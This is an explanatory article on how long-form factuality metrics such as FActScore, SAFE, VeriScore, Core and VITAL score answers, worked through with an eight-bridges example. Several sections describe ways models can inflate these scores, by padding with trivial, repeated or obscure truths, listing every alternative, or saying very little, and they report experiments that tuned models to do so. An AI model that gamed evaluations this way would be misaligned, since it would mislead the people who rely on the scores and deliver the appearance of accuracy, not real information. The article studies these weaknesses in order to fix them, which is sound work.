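# Measuring how informative an answer is without rewarding trivial truths

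## Why counting true statements rewards padding

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write answers several paragraphs long that mix true and false statements. To measure how far a reader can trust such an answer, researchers usually split it into short statements, check each one against an encyclopedia or a set of search results, and report the share that the sources support. This method locates errors precisely and works on any topic with available evidence.

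A true statement can tell the reader nothing because it is obvious, repeats the previous sentence, or is irrelevant to the question. Counting true statements still gives it full credit, so a long answer can outscore a better short one. This matters in practice because developers now train models to raise scores of this kind.

### From an answer to a number

The calculation begins with extraction, in which an evaluator, now almost always a second language model, rewrites the answer as a list of claims, or short statements that can each be checked separately. Whole sentences are too coarse for this. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that biographies written by ChatGPT averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supports with claims it does not.

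The evaluator then looks for evidence on each claim. A claim that the evidence bears out is a supported claim. If the answer contains T claims and S of them are supported, its factual precision is

P = S / T.

Precision says nothing about how much an answer covers, so later scores add a recall term. The evaluator picks a number K of supported claims that a full answer should reach, and recall at K is

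R = min(1, S / K).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR / (P + R), and is zero when no claim is supported. When S is at most K, it simplifies to 2S / (T + K), which makes the incentives easy to see.

Three tools brought these formulas into general use. Min and colleagues built FActScore for biographies. It checks "atomic facts" against Wikipedia, gives every fact the same weight and reports only precision. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, kept FActScore's extraction prompt but replaced Wikipedia with web search. It also added steps to rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims, and was published with the F1@K metric. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) narrowed extraction to claims that evidence could settle, which leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. It also dropped SAFE's relevance check, which had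 removed 11% of the claims in five texts, although more than half of those were relevant.

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore were all still in use in 2026. *It's All Training* (2026) reports FActScore for answers on 500 Wikipedia topics, and *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) applies a modified version to answers from GPT-5. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses both SAFE and VeriScore as baselines. Most work on the factuality of long answers has measured precision this way, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

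Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce on a given kind of task, so the standard for a complete answer depends on how much those models usually write. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that using a different pool of models can shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops recall for a similar reason and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. This avoids an arbitrary K but also removes the limit on credit for adding claims, so an answer with a hundred supported claims counts as ten times better than one with ten.

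### Eight bridges

Suppose exactly one of a city's eight bridges, bridge 5, is closed today. A driver knows that exactly one is closed but considers each bridge equally likely. The driver asks a chatbot which bridge is closed, and four answers are possible.

The direct answer is "Bridge 5 is closed." The padded answer opens with the same sentence and adds nine trivial truths (true statements the driver could already have taken for granted), such as "The city has eight bridges" and "Cars cannot cross a closed bridge." The wrong padded answer says bridge 4 is closed and adds the same nine truths. The vague answer is "The closed bridge is one of bridges 5 to 8." We assume K is 10 and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

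| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Padded | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong padded | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Precision gives the direct, padded and vague answers the same score, and it scores the wrong padded answer only ten points lower, although that answer gets wrong the one thing the driver asked. F1@10 does worse, giving the wrong padded answer about five times the score of the correct direct one, even though a driver who trusts the wrong answer may well set off for bridge 5.

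The wrong answer needs only two trivial truths, not nine, to beat the direct answer's score of 0.18. With n trivial truths, where n is at most 10, it scores 2n / (n + 11). Until an answer has K supported claims, each additional one raises F1@K, whatever its content. After that, recall is already full, but true padding still raises the precision of any answer that contains an error. With 99 trivial truths, the wrong answer reaches a precision of 99%.

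Lowering K from 10 to 1, to suit a question with a one-line answer, would give the direct answer a score of 1.0. The padded answer and the vague one would also score 1.0, though, and the wrong padded answer would score 0.95. A better K removes the penalty for brevity, but the score still doesn't distinguish an informative claim from an empty one.

Something close to this happened when Song and colleagues tested models on FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly call for short answers, where K was 4. GPT-4o averaged 3.39 claims per answer, with 74.7% supported. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, averaged 5.5 claims with 72.7% supported, but scored higher. After reading the claims, Song and colleagues attributed the difference to auxiliary information in Haiku's longer answers, and they call it debatable whether longer answers should always score higher. Some readers may have wanted that information,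 so favoring the longer answers was not necessarily a mistake.

### Ways to raise the score without informing anyone

Padding here means true text that adds nothing the reader needs. It takes several forms, and a fix for one may not fix the others.

Trivial truths are the clearest example of padding that raises a factuality score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote a handful of sample biographies made of obvious statements and another handful made of repeated ones. They had the language model Mistral-7B produce many more in each style, then tuned models to write that way. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the obvious ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% after being tuned to state the obvious.

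Jiang and colleagues also tested a full-scale version of the bridge example. They took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended sentences from the tuned models. With enough of these sentences, the altered biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals. Results like this led them to propose filtering the claims before counting them.

Adding obvious statements to an answer raises its score in proportion to the answer's original share of errors, so more accurate answers gain less. This fits the result for Mistral on medical questions scored with SAFE, where obvious statements raised the score only from 83.4% to 83.6%.

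The checking step probably also favours obvious claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims and compared the labels with VeriScore's. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So a specific, true claim is at some risk of being rejected because the search found no evidence for it, while an obvious claim like "The city has bridges" is at almost no risk.

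Repetition and paraphrase can raise the score even when the repeated claim is informative. Ten rewordings of "Bridge 5 is closed" count as ten supported claims and give an F1@10 of 1.0. Jiang and colleagues combine repetition with triviality in their example of a Joe Biden biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets perfect precision. Repetition does require at least one fact that the model can reliably get right, which may be why GPT-2 scored only 35.4% with this strategy.

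Consequences of a claim can pad an answer just as rewordings can. An answer that names bridge 5 as closed and then reports each of the other seven as open has eight supported claims and scores 0.89, though the driver could have inferred the last seven from the first. An answer that wrongly names bridge 4 as closed and reports the other seven as open has two errors and six true claims, and scores 0.67.

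Extraction can also add repetition that the answer itself doesn't contain. Song and colleagues show SAFE splitting one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. That one remark then counts several times, whether or not it is true. They also found the trivial claim "3.2 is a number" among those SAFE extracted.

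Filler claims are supported but irrelevant to the question. "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" could be true and new to the driver, so a test that removes obvious claims would keep it, but it doesn't help the driver cross the river. When Song and colleagues dropped the relevance check, they noted that they had not seen the kind of stray fact SAFE's designers worried about, such as a remark about the Nile in an answer about the Eiffel Tower. Two years later, Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for each method in their comparison that answered at length. A language model labeled the claims for relevance, and in their audit it was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so the true counts may be much lower.

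The hand-labelled version of FActScore partly guarded against padding. Its annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and 8% to 15% of the labels did so. The published scores can be reproduced only if those facts count in the denominator but earn no credit. The automated version, which made the score cheap enough to be widely used, checks only whether each fact is supported.

Another tactic is to list every alternative. Jiang and colleagues describe the answer that a coin landed both heads and tails, which cannot be true but gets 50% precision when split into two claims. In the bridge example, a model that guesses one of the eight bridges at random gets an F1@10 of 0.18 one time in eight and zero otherwise, an average of 0.02. If it lists all eight as closed, one claim is always true and its F1@10 is 0.11. Average precision is 12.5% either way. Neither answer helps the driver, but the average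 F1@10 is nearly five times as high for listing every bridge as for guessing one.

Saying very little, the opposite of padding, can raise precision. Min and colleagues warned from the start that a model that often declines to answer, or states fewer facts, may get a higher FActScore. ChatGPT declined 14% of their requests for a biography, and the score leaves those requests out. Two families of models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had nearly the same precision at equal size, although Vicuna gave about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca about 17. Min and colleagues therefore advise publishing the refusal rate and the number of facts beside the score.

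Recall at K stops models from scoring well by saying very little, as intended, but it does so by rewarding the number of true statements, and the easiest way to add true statements is padding. Raising K encourages more padding, while lowering it lets models say less.

### Truth and informativeness as separate labels

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to tempt models into repeating popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful. So is a model that offers true remarks on some other subject. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied to the mirror question that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer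 the question.

TruthfulQA also labels each answer for whether it is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. This second label changes how the models rank. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58.1% of the questions, and the smallest UnifiedQA model, a system tuned for question answering, was truthful on 58.0%. But 21.4% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 8.0% of UnifiedQA's.

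Measuring only informativeness would fail just as badly. With a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, GPT-3 gave informative answers 97.7% of the time but true ones only 12.5% of the time. The human participant gave answers that were both true and informative on 87% of the questions. Researchers still test on the benchmark, including Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*.

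In the bridge example, the wrong padded answer would be labeled untruthful, because one false statement makes the whole answer untruthful. The two labels wouldn't separate the direct answer from the padded one, since both are true and informative, and the vague answer would probably pass too because it rules out half the bridges. A yes-or-no label on a whole answer works for replies of about a sentence. For longer replies, an evaluator needs to grade how much the reader learns from the answer, and researchers have taken four views of what to credit.

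One approach still counts claims but removes, or gives less weight to, those that are trivial, repeated or irrelevant to the question. Another scores an answer by how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty, so naming bridge 5 scores higher than narrowing the choice to four bridges, and the nine trivial truths score zero. A third counts how many of the reader's questions the answer settles. The last has people compare answers and judge which is more informative.

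## Counting only claims that are informative, distinct and relevant

The wrong padded answer gets a factual precision of 90% even though the evaluator judges all ten of its claims correctly. The problem is the last step, which combines the ten verdicts into one number and gives the claim about bridge 4 the same weight as the claim that the city has eight bridges.

The strongest argument for repairing claim counts instead of replacing them is that extracting and checking claims produces a list that ties every point of credit to a sentence and a piece of evidence. With this list, which a single rating of the whole answer doesn't provide, anyone who thinks a score is unfair can find the entry responsible and dispute it. Filtering claims before counting them keeps this advantage if the filter records why it removed each claim. A person can confirm in a few seconds that claim 7 repeats claim 2,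 but would struggle to confirm that an answer deserves a 6. A research group can also add a filter to its existing tool without changing the other steps.

### How Core selects claims

Core, a filter built by Jiang and colleagues, shortens the list of claims from the extraction step. FActScore or a similar tool then checks the remaining claims as usual.

The evaluator first lists claims that seem safe to assume about anything in the domain. Jiang and colleagues call these bleached claims. Their list for biographies has nine entries: the subject is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities, is a star, and is known by somebody. The evaluator can write the list by hand or have a language model draft it.

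Each claim c from the answer then gets a weight that depends on how probable it is if the assumed claims H are true:

w(c) = −log P(c | H).

The weight is the claim's surprisal, so a claim that the assumptions make certain has zero weight. With base-2 logarithms, the weight is in bits, and halving the probability adds one bit. The probabilities come from a small language model that Jiang and colleagues trained to estimate how likely one sentence is given another. They decided against using word counts from a large body of text, partly because writers rarely state the obvious, so the counts would make obvious claims look improbable. Their model compares the claim with one assumed claim at a time, and Core uses the lowest resulting weight.

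A second model handles entailment, meaning that it judges whether one sentence follows from another. If a claim follows from any assumed claim, Core sets its weight to zero. It then subtracts a small constant from every weight, which pushes the obvious claims just below zero and gives the filter a reason to drop them. (The formula printed in the appendix has the condition the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

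Core selects claims by solving an integer programme. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core selects claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Core maximizes the total weight of the selected claims, Σ wᵢxᵢ, under two constraints.

To keep the claims distinct, one constraint requires xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever either of claims i and j entails the other. Ten rewordings of one fact can therefore count only once.

Core's other constraint requires at least a share p of the selected claims to be faithful, meaning that they follow from the sentences they were extracted from. Extraction sometimes produces unfaithful claims, such as "Bridge 5 is closed for good" from "Bridge 5 is closed today." In the programme, the constraint is Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0, where pᵢ is p − 1 for a faithful claim and p for an unfaithful one. With F faithful and U unfaithful claims selected, the sum is pU − (1 − p)F, which is at most zero exactly when F / (F + U) is at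 least p.

Because this is a limit on a share, the programme can add faithful trivial truths, at almost no penalty, to make room for unfaithful claims that may be worth several bits. With p at 0.5, each one makes room for one invented claim. A higher p means that more trivial truths are needed for each invented claim, but the programme can still add them.

The weights matter most when claims overlap. One sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins may yield four claims: that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, that he was the command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. Each claim entails the next, so only one can stay. Equal weights might keep "he was a pilot," but surprisal weights keep the first claim, because the most detailed claim is the least probable. This makes Core stricter than a plain count. If the answer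 gives the wrong year, a plain count gives three supported claims out of four, while Core gives zero out of one.

### The bridge and the coin

Suppose the evaluator's list for the bridge question includes "Exactly one of the city's eight bridges is closed today," and each of the nine trivial truths follows from some item on the list. The assumption about the bridges has to be a single sentence because Core conditions on one assumed claim at a time. Given that assumption, "Bridge 5 is closed" has a probability of 1/8 and a weight of 3 bits. The trivial truths all have weights just below zero, so Core keeps one claim from each answer.

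| Answer | Claims before Core | Claims after Core | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Padded | 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong padded | 10 | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| Vague | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

An answer that sends a driver to the wrong bridge can no longer score 90%, which was the worst fault of the plain count. Padding no longer raises the F1@10 score either, because the direct and padded answers each have one supported claim and score 0.18. But padding doesn't lower the score, even though the driver has to read ten sentences to find the useful one.

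The vague answer also still scores 100%. "The closed bridge is one of bridges 5 to 8" has a probability of 1/2 and therefore a weight of 1 bit, compared with 3 bits for the direct answer, but Core discards the weights after using them to choose claims.

In Jiang and colleagues' coin example, extraction produces three claims: "heads and tails," "heads" and "tails." The combined claim entails each half, so Core must choose between the combined claim and the pair of halves. It takes the combined claim when

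P(heads and tails) < P(heads) × P(tails).

The right side is 1/4 and the left side is essentially zero, so the combined claim is scored instead of its parts. Because the combined claim is false, the answer scores 0% instead of 50%. In general, a statement weighs the same as its two parts together if they are independent, and more if they conflict, as they do here. When the parts conflict, the statement has to be scored as a single claim.

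This protection works only if the extractor produces the combined claim. If a model writes "Bridge 1 is closed. Bridge 2 is closed," and so on up to bridge 8, the extractor receives eight separate sentences and no conjunction. The eight claims contradict one another, but none entails another, and Core forbids only entailment between claims. It therefore keeps all eight. Only one is true, so the precision is 12.5%, the same as without the filter.

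### What happened to padded biographies

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,024 people from Wikidata, spread evenly over four bands of popularity and four groups of continents, and kept 112 for the test. They used Mistral-7B to extract and check claims. They then scored answers from ordinary Mistral and the two tuned versions, with and without Core. They did the same for entertainment, places and medicine. Each cell below gives the percentage without Core, then with it.

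| Domain and underlying score | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Places, VeriScore | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 |
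| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

Ordinary text scores highest in every row with Core, but lowest in five of the six rows without it. Core doesn't reduce the scores of the uninformative biographies to zero, probably because a model as capable as Mistral includes some real facts even when it imitates empty prose. GPT-2 has much less factual knowledge, and its score on the same task drops from 82.2% to 0.7%.

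Core also limited the effect of padding on the partly falsified biographies. Without Core, these started at 47.7% on FActScore, against 54.0% for the originals. Adding six uninformative sentences raised their score above the originals', and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. With Core, the falsified versions started at 41.0% and reached only 42.2% after ten added sentences, while the originals scored 49.6%. Adding repetitive sentences had nearly the same effect, with final scores of 56.2% without Core and 43.0% with it. In the entertainment domain, where the originals scored 81.5%, the falsified versions needed 50 added sentences to overtake them without Core. With Core, the padded versions stayed below the originals.

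The medical row is harder to interpret. Scores for ordinary answers fall 12 points there, from 83.4% to 71.3%, while no other domain loses more than about six. Real medical answers may contain a lot of safe generalities that Core is right to discard, or Core may be discarding, as obvious or redundant, true advice that a patient would want. Preferring the most detailed claim in each chain would also lower the score, since details are easier to get wrong. The appendix lists the assumed claims only for biographies, so the paper doesn't show what counted as obvious in medicine.

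There is little direct evidence about ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues had one annotator rate 40 unmanipulated Mistral answers, 20 from which Core had removed many claims and 20 from which it had removed few. The answers with many removals scored 1.70 for triviality and 2.85 for repetitiveness, compared with 1.50 and 2.80 for the others. Jiang and colleagues call this a good correlation, but with a single rater and so few answers, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

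Extraction turned a Mistral answer about North Sentinel Island, an isolated island in the Bay of Bengal, into 80 claims, among them "Despite the risks," "In the 1970s" and, twice, "The Sentinelese are a people." Filtering changed the answer's precision by more than 80%. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of how much junk extraction adds, and the examples support that reading. But nobody had tampered with this answer, so the size of the change also means that, for some ordinary answers, the filter affects the score more than the fact-checking does.

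### A proportion of whatever survives

Core's algorithm, as described in the appendix, returns a list of claims, and the underlying tool reports the share of them that are supported. An answer with one informative true claim therefore scores 100%, as does an answer with thirty such claims. Core doesn't penalize a model for keeping its precision high by saying very little. Jiang and colleagues report only precision, but Core could be combined with a recall term. The combination should work better than F1@K does now because repeated and obvious claims would no longer count toward K.

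Obscure facts are a bigger loophole. "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" is useless to the driver, but no assumed claim makes it likely. If the driver could only have dated the opening to within a century, the claim weighs about 6.6 bits, more than twice as much as the claim that answers the question. A model could wrongly say that bridge 4 is closed, add nine true facts about the ages, lengths and architects of the bridges, and score 90% with Core, the same score the wrong padded answer got without Core. Obscure truths are harder to produce than obvious ones because the model has to know them or look them up, but that isn't much of an obstacle for a model with a search engine.

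Jiang and colleagues anticipate this with an optional multiplier. A language model judges whether the sentence a claim came from is relevant, and Core multiplies the claim's weight by 1 if it is and by 0 if it isn't. As printed, the programme can still select an irrelevant claim, because adding a weight of zero doesn't change the total. And because the model judges whole sentences, irrelevant details in a relevant sentence still count. "Bridge 4, a steel arch of 212 meters that opened in 1931, is closed" is plainly relevant, and if everything in it but the closure is true, it contributes three supported claims out of four. The experiments used only obvious or repetitive padding, so they don't show how well the multiplier works against obscure facts.

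Jiang and colleagues swapped in two alternative entailment models and found that scores for individual answers correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. This suggests that the choice of model matters little in routine use, but it is weak evidence about manipulated answers. The comparison used ordinary Mistral biographies, whose average score Core barely changes, so the results would have agreed closely almost regardless of the model. Judging by their names, all three models were also trained on several of the same datasets, so they may make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues didn't vary the model that estimates the probabilities.

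The bridge question shows how much an entailment error could change a score. Suppose an answer wrongly names bridge 4 as closed and reports the other seven as open. If the entailment model uses the fact that only one bridge is closed, it will classify the seven "open" claims as implied by the claim about bridge 4. Each "open" claim has a probability of 7/8 and weighs about 0.19 bits, so the seven together weigh 1.35 bits, while the claim about bridge 4 weighs 3. Core therefore keeps the claim about bridge 4, which is false, and the answer scores 0%. But if the model compares the sentences in isolation, "Bridge 4 is closed" doesn't imply that bridge 1 is open. Core then keeps all eight claims, six of which are true, and the same answer scores 75%.

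The assumed claims cause a less obvious problem. The biography list includes "is famous" and "is a star", although these are false of most people. When an answer wrongly calls an unknown dentist famous, Core drops the claim as obvious before anyone checks it, so the error doesn't lower the score. Conversely, "Barack Obama was president of the United States" counts as highly surprising if the only assumption is that Obama is a person. The list describes what holds across a domain, which can differ greatly from what a given reader already knows.

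None of the models in these experiments had been tuned to beat Core. Jiang and colleagues say Core isn't guaranteed to stop every kind of manipulation.

### Weighting claims by importance

A surprising claim can be irrelevant, so another method scores claims by how much they matter to the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) opens with the question of how many planets the solar system has. One long answer says eight and describes the planets. Another describes the planets but never gives the number. A third says nine and gets everything else right. All three receive similarly high precision and recall. Those scores also don't distinguish an answer that says "nine" from one that only swaps Earth and Venus in the order of the planets.

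Their method, VITAL, adds a step after extraction. GPT-4o, the language model used throughout the study, receives the question and the list of claims, ranks them and labels each one as vital, okay or less important. Its instructions are to ignore whether a claim is true, so "there are nine planets" is as vital as "there are eight." The score is then

VITAL precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims.

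A stricter version flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. Two companion scores measure recall the same way, using lists of facts that an answer should contain.

This formula gives full weight to vital claims and none to the rest. *MAD-Fact* (2025) instead uses graded weights, dividing the total weight of the supported claims by that of all claims. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but left them out of the main method because using them assumes that each claim matters strictly more than the next. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how to set such weights.

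Unlike Core, VITAL can filter out irrelevant facts in the bridge question. It would presumably give "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" the lowest label and drop it, so the answer with a wrong bridge among nine obscure facts would score 0%. But VITAL has no rule against repetition, so an answer can dilute a false claim by restating one true vital claim five times, which Core would prevent. The two filters would complement each other, and neither paper tests them together.

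To test VITAL, Wanner and colleagues took 6,733 questions from six datasets and had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. The same model then edited each answer twice, once to remove the key information and once to falsify it, leaving the rest alone. In one example, an answer about the Apache leader Geronimo came to say that he belonged to the Sioux. These are the percentages for the 3,000 questions that have a single correct answer:

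| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| VITAL precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

Falsifying a key fact lowers an answer's FActScore by 6 points and its VITAL precision by 24. The flag marks nine in ten of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. In an even mix of the two, about a third of the flagged answers would be originals. Some of those surely contain real errors, but the study doesn't establish how many.

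Removing the key fact hardly changes VITAL precision and makes a flag slightly less likely. This follows from the formula. In an example about who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody," the original answer has 22 claims, and only the two that name the songwriters are vital. Without them, precision becomes zero divided by zero, and the answer isn't flagged because it has no vital claim to get wrong. Ten trivial truths about bridges that leave out which one is closed would pass the same way. Detecting missing facts requires VITAL's recall scores. For single-answer responses, removing the key fact lowers recall of vital facts by 25 points.

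The same example shows that the labels can be inconsistent. In the original answer, GPT-4o labeled the claim that the duo wrote the song specifically for Whitney Houston as okay. In the falsified version, which names two other songwriters, it labeled nearly the same claim as vital, along with the claim that "the duo" wrote the song. If the checker accepts those two claims, the falsified answer still has a VITAL precision of 50%, even though both names are wrong.

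VITAL helps less with open-ended requests such as "tell me about George Washington." For these requests, falsifying the key information lowered FActScore from 83.6% to 78.8% and VITAL precision from 82.7% to 75.4%, so VITAL's advantage is small. GPT-4o labeled about 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open-ended answer as vital, compared with 4 of 22 in a single-answer one. Wanner and colleagues explain that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace.

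The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which fact was most important, altered it, labeled the claims by importance and checked them. Good results show that its judgments of importance are consistent with each other. Wanner and colleagues see no reason to expect a different result from another model, but they acknowledge that such labels may carry the model's biases. They leave open how to align the weights with what users want.

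### Relevance filters

Filtering for relevance is a coarser version of the same idea. A language model decides whether each claim bears on the question, and the evaluator leaves out those that don't. SAFE does this in the second of its five steps, after rewriting vague references and before writing search queries, searching and reaching a verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) criticizes the amount of processing this takes, since a long answer can contain hundreds of claims, though the relevance check does avoid searches for the claims it rejects.

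An evaluator can either remove irrelevant claims from the count or keep them in the denominator without giving them credit. Suppose an answer names bridge 5 correctly and adds nine true facts about the history of the bridges. If the evaluator removes those nine, the precision is 1/1, or 100%. If it keeps them, as in the hand-labeled version of FActScore, the precision is 1/10. SAFE, Core and VITAL all remove irrelevant claims. Keeping them discourages padding, but it also means that an aside a driver might find useful, such as that bridge 6 has a long queue, lowers precision as much as a false claim does.

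The main objection to these filters is that they throw away good claims, which is why Song and colleagues left the relevance check out of VeriScore. This happens partly because relevance is hard to define precisely. Amatya and colleagues wrote a detailed rule for biographies that counts facts about the subject's life, family, education and work as relevant, but not facts mainly about a related person or place. Two people applying the rule still disagreed on one claim in six, so an automated filter's judgments are unlikely to be more certain.

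Developers can also keep all the claims and measure relevance separately. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a helpfulness score for the whole answer alongside its factual precision, to catch answers that are correct but irrelevant. This avoids deleting good claims, but a low helpfulness score, unlike a claim-by-claim list, doesn't identify the sentence at fault.

### How many claims are enough

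Filters fix the precision measure, but they don't determine how much a complete answer should contain. In F1@K, that depends on K, which is a median over whichever models the researchers tested.

The objection is that this median reflects how much a group of models writes rather than what any question requires. If the median is 10, a concise answer with 10 claims, all supported, scores 1.0. If researchers later repeat the test on newer models that write twice as much, the median rises to 20, and the same answer to the same question scores 2 × 10 / (10 + 20), or 0.67. If the newer models write more because developers trained them on a score that favors length, their padding raises the standard for completeness. The same median also applies to every question of a given kind, whether it calls for one fact or thirty.

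Papers that report a VeriScore don't all compute K in the same way. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, whereas *Only Say What You Know* describes K as the median number of supported claims. For models that typically write 20 claims and get half of them right, K would be 20 under the first definition and 10 under the second, so a typical answer would score 0.50 under the first and 0.67 under the second.

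*Learning to Reason for Factuality* also objects that recall can exceed 1, but the formula Song and colleagues published caps recall at 1.

The choice of K is mainly a problem when someone compares scores between papers or treats a small difference in F1@K as progress. Within a single test, every model faces the same K, and Amatya and colleagues found that the ranking of the systems they compared mostly stayed the same when K changed. If Core were used to filter out repeated and obvious claims, a median taken over unfiltered answers would be too high for almost every model, so the evaluator would have to recompute K from the filtered lists.

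Publishing a fixed K for each benchmark would stop the drift, but K would still be a guess about what readers need. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall against facts drawn from documents retrieved for the question instead of against K, so the standard no longer depends on how much other models write.

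## Information as a reduction in the reader's uncertainty

Core uses one rule to drop obvious claims and another to drop repeated ones, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as obvious. Information theory handles both with a single definition, which measures how much an answer narrows down the possibilities the reader still considers open. A truth the reader already expected or has just read narrows down nothing, so it scores zero.

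### Counting excluded possibilities

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured a message by its surprisal, the quantity Core uses to weight claims. But he was studying how signals are transmitted, and he deliberately left out their meaning. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) applied the idea to what sentences mean.

The content of a sentence, in their theory, is the set of possible situations it rules out. They measured the amount of content in two ways:

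cont(s) = 1 − P(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ P(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of the sentence before any evidence comes in. If all situations are equally likely, cont is the share of them that the sentence excludes. The second measure, inf, is the sentence's surprisal in bits. For a reader who already knows k, the information in s is whatever s adds:

inf(s | k) = inf(s and k) − inf(k).

When the reader's knowledge k implies a statement s, learning s reduces the reader's uncertainty by zero. This covers trivial truths, which follow from what the reader knew at the start, and repetitions, which follow from what the reader has just learned.

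In the bridge example, the direct answer carries 3 bits and the vague one 1 bit, the same as their weights in Core. The nine trivial truths carry 0 bits, so the padded answer also gets 3 bits. As with Core, padding does not change the score.

Supporters of this approach can point to two further advantages over counting claims. It separates the direct answer from the vague one, which factual precision and Core both score at 100%. It also makes K unnecessary, because this driver lacks only 3 bits of information about the closure, so no answer can provide more than that, however much other models write.

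### False answers and contradictions

"Bridge 4 is closed" excludes seven of the eight possibilities, just as "Bridge 5 is closed" does, so it also carries 3 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this because they defined information as what a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true. They also accepted that a contradiction, which rules out every possible situation, has a cont of 1 and an infinite inf, and they described such a sentence as "too informative to be true." That may be tolerable in a theory of meaning, but a scoring rule built on it would give its highest score to a chatbot that named each of the eight bridges in turn as the only closed one.

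The philosopher Luciano Floridi called this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox and replied that only true statements count as information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) sets out the resulting formula. Floridi places each statement at a distance θ from the actual situation. An exact description is at 0, a statement true in every situation is at +1, and a contradiction is supposed to be at −1. Its informativeness is then

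ι = 1 − θ²,

which is zero at both ends.

*Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (Coghill, 2025) argues that the formula doesn't quite achieve this. For false statements, Floridi uses the share of component claims that are false to calculate the distance. "Bridge 5 is closed and bridge 5 is open" has two components, exactly one of which is false, so its distance is −1/2 and its informativeness is 3/4. A consistent description that gets every detail wrong has a distance of −1 and an informativeness of zero, which is lower than the contradiction's.

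Coghill's own measure treats vacuity and misinformation as separate quantities and subtracts both:

informativeness = 1 − misinformation − vacuity.

Contradictions and tautologies now score zero, as intended. But every statement gets the same score as its denial, so "Bridge 5 is closed" ties with "Bridge 5 is open." Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who never does. Someone who knows which guard is which can learn the right door from either. But the lie is useful only because the listener knows it is a lie. A driver who asks a chatbot for directions doesn't know whether the answer is true, so the measure can't serve as a score for answers.

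An evaluator who knows which bridge is closed has a simpler way out, which is to track the probability the reader gives to the true answer. If that probability is p before reading and q afterward, the gain is

log₂(q / p).

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for a language model working through a problem. The paper distinguishes it from a fall in the model's entropy, which is the model's average surprisal and measures its overall uncertainty. The two can differ because a reader can become more certain of something false.

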